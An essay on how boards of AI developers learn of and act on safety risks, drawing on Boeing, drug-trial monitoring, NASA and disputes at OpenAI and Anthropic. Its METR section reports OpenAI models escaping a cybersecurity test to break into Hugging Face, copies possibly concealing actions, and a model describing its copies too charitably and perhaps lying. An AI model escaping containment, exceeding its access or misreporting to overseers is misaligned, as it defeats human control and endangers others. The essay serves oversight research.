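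Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations. The judges replied that compliance did not show that the directors themselves had tried to oversee safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. An AI developer could likewise comply with every law on publishing safety reports while its directors failed in their own duty. The case later settled for $60 million, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

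### Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

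People inside Boeing had seen signs of danger. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

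The board had committees for audit, finance, pay, nominations and classified programmes, but none for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk, but focused mainly on financial risk. Managers had their own process for reviewing safety, but it was not connected to the board. Directors heard about safety when the chief executive, who also chaired the board, chose to raise it. After the first crash, more than three weeks passed before the directors held a call about it, and attendance was optional.

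Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the plane, tried to go around his managers. In June 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and recommended stopping the production line. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, and in February 2019 to the board. The second crash came less than a month later. Pierson was worried about production quality, whereas investigators mainly blamed the software, so acting on his letter might not have prevented the crash. But a safety committee would at least have given the board an obvious place to refer him.

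In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors. The judge found that the complaint supported an inference that the board had made no good-faith effort to set up a system for overseeing aircraft safety and had treated the first crash, a red flag, mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who did certification work and to add a director with safety experience.

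Boeing had already changed its reporting lines in 2019, when its board created an Aerospace Safety Committee. Engineers throughout the company began reporting to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of their business units. A new safety organisation took charge of safety reviews and employees' concerns, and its head reported jointly to the chief engineer and the board's committee.

These were sensible changes, but in January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The next month, five years after the crashes, a group of experts reported to the regulator that many Boeing employees doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation. The group said that the new structure gave managers less opportunity to retaliate against certification staff, but that they could still do so through salaries and the rankings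 used to decide whom to furlough.

### Officers have the duty too

A board with a good reporting system can still miss a warning if an executive withholds it. In January 2023, in a case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held for the first time that executives, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The judge said that executives must gather information about their own areas and report red flags upward, and that they may also have to report especially serious red flags that arise outside those areas.

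This is perhaps the most useful of the three rulings for an AI company. OpenAI's directors could easily show that they have a safety committee, but a head of safety or research who deliberately kept a dangerous test result from that committee could now face a claim personally. The threat is modest, though, because shareholders must still prove bad faith. The court dismissed the McDonald's suit about five weeks later after finding that the directors had responded to the problem. Members of the public also cannot sue under this duty when the company puts them at risk.

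### Who heads safety at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had headed safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had now put safety under a research leader twice in less than two years.

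The merger may have advantages, because safety staff who work closely with researchers see new models sooner and may find it easier to change how the company trains those models. But the person who has to present a worrying result also leads some of the research that the result might delay. A warning from Jain's teams sent up the management line would have to get past Jain and Glaese before it reached the top executives, let alone the board.

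The next month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over particular risks. They disagreed about whether this amounted to disbanding the team. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

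The board should care about who combines the evidence on a model's risks. A model might be slightly worrying in cybersecurity and in self-improvement, but very worrying when someone considers the two together. If combining the evidence is Jain's job, directors depend heavily on one person, whom managers can replace. OpenAI could easily reduce this dependence by requiring the Safety and Security Committee to approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of safety.

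### The author of the safety reports resigns

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years there. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and led the drafting of the company's safety framework, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). Few people are likely to have known more about what those reports included and omitted.

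In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson praised his former colleagues but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He later told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

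OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new Astra model that week because it had failed the company's own safety tests. This is good evidence that bad news sometimes gets through management and changes a decision.

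Robinson criticized speed and habits, and did not accuse anyone of hiding a result. Formal channels can easily miss such a complaint because there is no single incident to investigate. It is not publicly known whether he raised it with the Safety and Security Committee before taking it to a magazine. The committee could make sure it hears such complaints by interviewing every departing senior member of the safety staff without management present.

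### The three dismissed researchers

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies at OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The three deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the company's norms. They also mention a rumour about a memo to the board, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

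| | What the researcher says |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
| Wang | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident |
| Balesni | He was working with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor, in discussion with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

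OpenAI gives a different account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

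Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company with dangerous models has to protect its secrets, and a researcher can be sincere about safety and still break the rules. But two of the three had just investigated one of OpenAI's most embarrassing failures, and Korbak says the head of safety, a manager, told him he was no longer trusted.

The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company and to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. It also asks OpenAI not to make models harder to monitor. Researchers currently learn a good deal from the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the three say this method is becoming less reliable.

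The dismissals could make problems harder to detect even if they were fair. If colleagues believe that the three lost their jobs for raising concerns, fewer will raise their own, and a separate reporting line soon becomes almost useless, as in the earlier calculation. OpenAI can't easily fix this by telling staff that management had good reasons, because they distrust management. But the Safety and Security Committee could hire its own lawyer, examine the evidence and tell staff whether it agreed. It could also require its own approval before OpenAI dismisses anyone who has investigated a safety incident in the past year. There appears to be no public record of a reply from the committee.

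### Anthropic's channel and California's law

The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. The officer had to update the board on serious cases and general trends, and reports about the officer's conduct could go to one or more directors instead. Anthropic promised to protect staff who made reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

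The exception for the officer's own conduct is important because the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders, became the officer in 2024. A founder has the advantage of being hard for other executives to pressure, but an employee may hesitate to tell one founder that another has made a mistake. It would be safer to send every report to an outside director as well. Another limitation is that the channel was for reporting breaches of the framework, not for a researcher's concern that the framework itself was too weak.

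Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director does not go to that person.

The law also prohibits retaliation against these employees for reporting a reasonable belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the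 same way without the report.

SB 53's protections for employees who report problems have two large gaps. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a researcher who sees a misleading slide may not know whether the problem is that serious. The law also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees may safely report, so it would probably not have protected Korbak for anything he told METR, although other laws might have.

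The quarterly report to directors is the most valuable part, because it doesn't depend on their knowing what to ask for. Directors should read the original reports as well as management's summary of them. Anthropic could also voluntarily send the reports to its trustees, who are not directors. If a quarter passes with no reports, directors should ask why. At a company where many of the safety staff are privately worried about the strongest models, a lack of reports probably means that staff don't trust the reporting channel.

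## Technical advice: who can check management's account for the board

A board that reads staff reports every quarter still has to decide which ones matter. If a researcher writes that a test for deception was too easy, and the head of safety replies that it was fine, most directors can't tell who is right. They need advice from someone who understands the test and does not answer to the head of safety.

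### Four kinds of adviser

A scientific advisory board is a panel of outside experts who help management. An internal safety group is made up of employees who review evidence and advise executives. A board can also retain its own experts, as Wells Fargo's directors did when they hired a law firm to investigate the bank. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside the company with access to some of its systems. The table shows how these arrangements usually work.

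| | Who appoints it | Who pays | Raw evidence it sees | Whom it reports to | May it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific advisory board | Management | The company | Mostly what management presents | Management | Rarely |
| Internal safety group | Management | The company | Potentially everything | Executives, sometimes with a copy to the board | Only through the company |
| Experts retained by the board | Directors | The company, on the board's orders | Whatever the board can demand | Directors | Rarely |
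| Embedded evaluator | So far, mostly management | Donors or the company | A lot, within negotiated limits | Management and the public, occasionally the board | Usually, after redactions |

Experts work for the directors only if the board hires them. The directors then choose the questions and hear the answers first. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to let their audit committees hire their own advisers at the company's expense. The law gives no such power to a committee that reviews AI safety, but a board could easily add it to the committee's charter.

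When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it said it would retain outside experts to support the committee. One was Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity official who already advised OpenAI on security. He knew the subject well, but an adviser to management may end up checking plans he helped to make.

### Drug trials: a committee that sees the results first

Large drug trials often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of independent doctors and statisticians. The process usually works like this:

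1. Before the trial, the sponsor, often a drug company, appoints the committee and agrees with it on what results would justify stopping early.
2. Patients receive either the new drug or a comparison treatment. In a blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor's managers do not know who is getting which.
3. At set points, a separate statistician who does know compares the two groups and shows the committee the results in a closed meeting.
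4. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. If the trial continues, the committee normally keeps the figures to itself.
5. The sponsor decides, though it would have great trouble explaining to regulators why it had ignored a recommendation to stop.

In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug, on about 15,000 patients. On 30 November Pfizer's chief executive told investors that the drug would be one of the most important medicines of its generation. Two days later Pfizer learned from the trial's monitoring committee that 82 patients on the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and it stopped the trial. The groups were almost equal in size, so if the drug had made no difference, a gap that large would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time.

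Pfizer's chief executive did not know about the difference in deaths between the groups, so he was not hiding it. The arrangement protects patients from executives who are sincerely optimistic as well as from dishonest ones. It also shows that advisers can be useful even if the company appoints and pays them, as long as the evidence reaches them without passing through management.

AI developers can't copy all of this. Their own staff run most safety tests and watch the results come in, and a committee can't specify every dangerous behaviour in advance. But a developer could send raw results to the board's expert and to managers at the same time, and agree beforehand which results would require a meeting. In the earlier sabotage example, the expert would have seen the results of the long tests before averaging obscured them. Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive on Anthropic's board,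 must know this system well and would be a good person to propose a version of it.

### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the managers responsible for the shuttle's budget and launch dates also controlled its technical requirements and could waive them. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. The investigators proposed an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical requirements, decide every request to waive them, including requests to fly with a known defect, judge which events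 counted as anomalies, and verify that the shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA created such an authority under its chief engineer in late 2004, but reorganised it in 2006, moving much of the responsibility to engineering departments at its field centres, which remained separate from the programme managers. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, and their staff can appeal a disagreement up to the agency's head. This is weaker than a single body that makes the final decision on every waiver, but it preserves the separation the investigators wanted.

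The arrangement faced a difficult test in the summer of 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he knew who disagreed with him and why, unlike the managers who never saw pictures of Columbia's wing.

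### Advisers inside the AI companies

OpenAI has an internal safety group, the Safety Advisory Group, which sends its recommendations to the chief executive. One option, based on NASA's model, is to give such a group its own budget and let it take disagreements to the board.

OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council is harder to classify. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the council, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee, and wrote that all three were responsible for overseeing safety. They did not explain what evidence the council sees or whether it answers to management or to the directors. Without knowing that, outsiders should not count the council as a check on management.

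Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which reviews the company's reports on the risks of its models. The nonprofit evaluator METR received an unredacted draft of one of these reviews, so it could compare Anthropic's report with the team's assessment of it. Anthropic's directors should ask to see these drafts too.

Google DeepMind has had a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, the second led by co-founder Shane Legg. Both are internal, so they can inform executives well without giving Alphabet's directors a view independent of management's.

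Advisers appointed by management may be frank but still not last long. DeepMind once had more independent advisers, nine unpaid outsiders it appointed in 2016 to review its health business. They commissioned a security audit and published two annual reports that included criticism. The panel ended after Google decided in 2018 to absorb the health business.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

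OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside review so far of a safety failure at an AI company.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with the company on 29 July to answer seven questions. Six were about which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

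METR had good access to the evidence on these questions. It received about 1,300 transcripts of models' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the models exchanged. It also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

METR could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the copies that took part. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing that model. METR had to request data and could not search OpenAI's systems itself. A day before the agreement, METR had published proposals for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these included letting outsiders run the models involved and analyse their training data.

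The agreement excluded questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem, which a board would especially want someone to check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that one of the company's teams had seen early signs of the behaviour in late May. The leaders who responded to the server crash in early July did not grasp the significance of those signs. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how this had happened, so management was examining its own failure to pass on a warning.

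OpenAI's management seems to have commissioned the review. METR says it had an agreement with the company and reported to it privately, and there appears to be no public record of METR reporting to the directors. In a letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in overseeing the outside auditors. He wanted an answer by 24 September (Blumenthal 2026), but OpenAI does not seem to have published one.

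Citing the *New York Times*, Blumenthal also complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week. METR's account partly supports him. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, but to OpenAI's credit, it invited the reviewers back twice with more data after they pointed out gaps. METR says it substantially expanded and revised its findings as a result.

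Those extra visits show how much a reviewer's view depends on who selects the evidence. At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR received most of the rest on the third visit. A board's expert can reduce management's influence over the evidence by choosing transcripts at random. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain something alarming that management has not mentioned. The chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, but it could be zero if management picks the 50.

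A reader can find an alarming transcript and still miss what is wrong with it. Many transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. Some of the copies involved in the incident were of this same model, and it tended to describe the copies' behaviour too charitably. METR could not rule out that it had lied. A board's expert should also use a model from a different developer and read some transcripts in full.

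The review is good evidence about what the models did, but directors can learn almost nothing from it about how well management handled the problem. To find out, a board would have had to write its own questions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The incident made outside evaluation much more popular. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to calls for outside evaluation from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX. But a social media post commits a company to much less than a signed agreement with a named evaluator.

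Anthropic announced such an agreement in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR's team would have "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team and that the company cannot veto publication. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive details (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

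METR had already checked some of Anthropic's work from outside. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. This access helps catch downplaying, because a reviewer who has read the removed passages can judge whether the public version gives a fair picture without them.

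OpenAI followed in November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

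The table compares METR's August review with two of the later arrangements. The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Transluce at OpenAI, from December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Three people, six days | Six people | Six weeks |
| Access | Transcripts and interviews, but not the main model | Similar to that of an employee | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
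| Limits on publishing | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Anthropic can require some redactions | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Known route to directors | None | None | The Safety and Security Committee gets the full findings |

The last row matters most for a board. Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions to the committee, and it will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. Its access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and Transluce says it is not "employee-level". But directors will receive its unredacted findings without having to ask management.

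This helps with the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The ban is a serious loss for the public, because employees at both companies reportedly worry most about these models, but the committee's members can still read everything Transluce found.

In September, Altman pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that OpenAI's programme does not keep that pledge. Researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They are right that evaluators do not have the same access as employees, though OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

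Evaluators who stay for months can also help with models that are never released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single products, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone was releasing a model. METR also gave each company a private report, which directors should receive because the companies approved which non-public information went into the public one.

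### Leaks

Companies have good reasons to worry about outsiders who know how their models work. An evaluator might reveal a trade secret or a way around a safeguard, and hackers target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

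Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the risk of leaks by having evaluators work on company premises with company equipment. Staff who talk to evaluators also need clear written rules, especially now that OpenAI has dismissed the researcher who was METR's technical contact. The risk of leaks is mainly a reason to limit what evaluators publish. Directors already have a duty to protect the company's secrets, so it is a poor reason to keep the findings from them.

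OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But directors should get the findings when the delay begins, because by the end management may be able to present the problem as solved.

### Depending on the company's goodwill

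METR does not depend on OpenAI for money, since it takes no payment for such reviews and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it can investigate a company only if the company gives it access. In its August report, METR admitted it worried that a harsh review might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. That worry affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions.

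This unusually honest admission matters because an evaluator may never change a finding and still describe it in gentler words. A board trying to detect downplaying needs to know what the harsher words would have been. Directors could ask to speak with the evaluators without management present, as audit committees do with auditors.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to use several evaluators that have no other significant business with them and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. Some evaluators may not meet this standard. Anthropic is working with Accenture, a consultancy with which it has a large commercial partnership. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such firms may do excellent technical work, but a board should not rely on them alone to contradict management.

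Using several evaluators helps less if the same executive can decline to renew all of them. It would be safer for the Safety and Security Committee to choose the evaluators, give them fixed terms of two or three years, and approve any decision to end their access early. Blumenthal wants the law to require independent audits, which would mean evaluators no longer needed an invitation.

### Handing over judgement

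Directors with good advisers may stop thinking for themselves. Delaware law somewhat encourages this by protecting directors who rely in good faith on an expert the company has chosen with reasonable care. A banker on the board who doesn't understand a safety test could commission a report, read the conclusion and feel that he had done his duty.

An impressive adviser can know less than a director assumes. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is useful for directors to remember, because an evaluator can spend months inside a company and still run a poor test. Directors don't need to be engineers to ask what the evaluators requested and did not get, which conclusion they are least sure of, and whether any of them disagreed. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano can help the rest of OpenAI's committee understand the answers.

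Advisers also can't make the final decision for a board. An evaluator might estimate that a model will sabotage its work once in 10,000 long tasks. Judging whether that estimate is sound takes technical skill, but it is the directors' job to decide whether to accept such a risk when most of the people exposed to it have no say.

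## Authority: whether a board can act on what it learns

Directors who decide that a risk is too high still need the power to enforce that decision. A board's legal power is what the law and the company's charter allow it to order. Its practical power depends on whether staff and investors comply, and on who can replace the directors. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had almost complete legal power over the company, but it fired the chief executive and had to reinstate him within five days.

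### Five days in November

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, so investors could not vote them out. On Friday 17 November four of the six directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, dismissed Sam Altman in a video call. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

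The directors had made Mira Murati interim chief executive, but they did not give her or the other executives an explanation that satisfied them. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that Altman's dismissal stemmed from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or anything to do with the company's finances, safety or security. The directors approached Dario Amodei about taking over OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic, and he declined. By Sunday night they had replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Bloomberg reported that even Shear did not plan to stay unless the directors gave him their reasons in writing.

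Staff and investors had a lot to lose. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse would probably have ended the sale. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, announced on Monday that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined.

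The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a short summary in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. According to the summary, the old directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The lawyers attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, warning the people whose support they needed, or letting Altman respond.

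### Evidence that almost nobody saw

The directors had evidence in a 52-page memo about Altman by Sutskever, who later testified that most of its screenshots came from Murati. But no outside lawyer had tested the evidence, and the directors did not show it to the staff. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had never met, who had given them a one-sentence statement without explaining it.

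Toner later explained that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. That fear was reasonable, but it explains only why they surprised everyone on Friday, not why they were still saying so little on Saturday, when he already knew. They could have prepared a statement with three documented examples to publish within an hour of firing him, and lined up a successor who had read the evidence and agreed with them.

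Dismissing a popular founder is also the hardest decision to defend. Staff who would revolt over a dismissal might complain but keep working if the board delayed one model by a month. A board that finds a problem would do better to start with the smallest step that fixes it, and to reserve dismissal for a chief executive who obstructs that step.

### The case that they were wrong

Altman's defenders think the directors failed because they were wrong about him. The people who worked with him every day overwhelmingly wanted him back, and one of the four directors who dismissed him signed the employees' letter. A problem may not be serious if directors can't persuade any senior executive that it is.

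This argument has some force, but the employees had money at stake and had seen little of the evidence. WilmerHale's findings are also weaker support for Altman than they seem, because the two directors who oversaw the review had gained their seats through the deal that brought him back. Several people have since testified under oath that they doubted his candour. Most plausibly, the directors had good reason to distrust what he told them, but were still wrong to dismiss him without preparation. The case also offers limited evidence about hidden safety problems, since the directors never publicly identified one.

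Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He told Gioino that Altman is still in charge, and that the directors who cared about safety and many of the researchers who shared their concerns have left. He and Idan Reiter compare those directors to the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let the independent directors protect Ben & Jerry's social mission, even against Unilever's wishes. In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's directors refused to renew an Israeli company's licence to sell the ice cream. Unilever overrode them the next year by giving the Israeli company permanent rights, and it later got rid of its ice cream business.

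Fried's pattern rests on two cases, and he knows of only one other company that has had guardians of this kind, Anthropic. Both cases suggest that directors who use an unusual power without allies may lose the dispute and then the power itself.

### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, an effort that Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces back to Altman's dismissal and return. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions. The main ones for a board that has found a problem are:

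- The OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays with the nonprofit. A contract gives it an effective right to approve what the company does about safety and security.
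- The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds for release.
- OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority. It must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in who controls the company, or to a change in its mission.

The power to halt a release that meets the thresholds is especially useful when managers downplay a risk. If they decide that a model's help with biological weapons is not quite "significant", the committee can halt the release without winning an argument about the word.

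Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the conditions a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no special control, but it also identifies gaps. The memorandum does not fully define the SSC's powers, and it refers to a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI had not published. The memorandum mentions halting a release, but not halting training or stopping OpenAI from using a model internally. The committee could argue that "mitigation measures" covers both, but it would be better to settle this in writing now, given the staff's worries about unreleased models.

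The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness, because a board normally chooses the members of its own committees. The memorandum requires notice to California of a change to the committee's authority, but not of a change to its membership. A majority unhappy with Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano could replace them with more agreeable people without changing the SSC's powers. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps teach.

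Investors also have some power, because shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares in October 2025. If every share carries one vote, removing a director without the nonprofit's support would take about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74). The nonprofit would then choose the replacement, so investors could disrupt the board but would have trouble taking control of it. Not For Private Gain treats the nonprofit's own incentives as a greater concern. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed.

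### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most directors, but the stock that gives it this power carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing, the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management.

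Trustees who wanted to stop a release would therefore have to persuade their directors or replace them. The trust needs all four of its seats for a majority on the seven-seat board, and one is vacant. Zinner reports that one of the four also has an additional approval requirement, so the trust's majority may depend on someone else's consent. If the trust has to work through its directors, it can block major decisions only in a loose sense, although shortly before the filing Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described it as able to block them. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Advance warning is valuable because replacing a director takes time.

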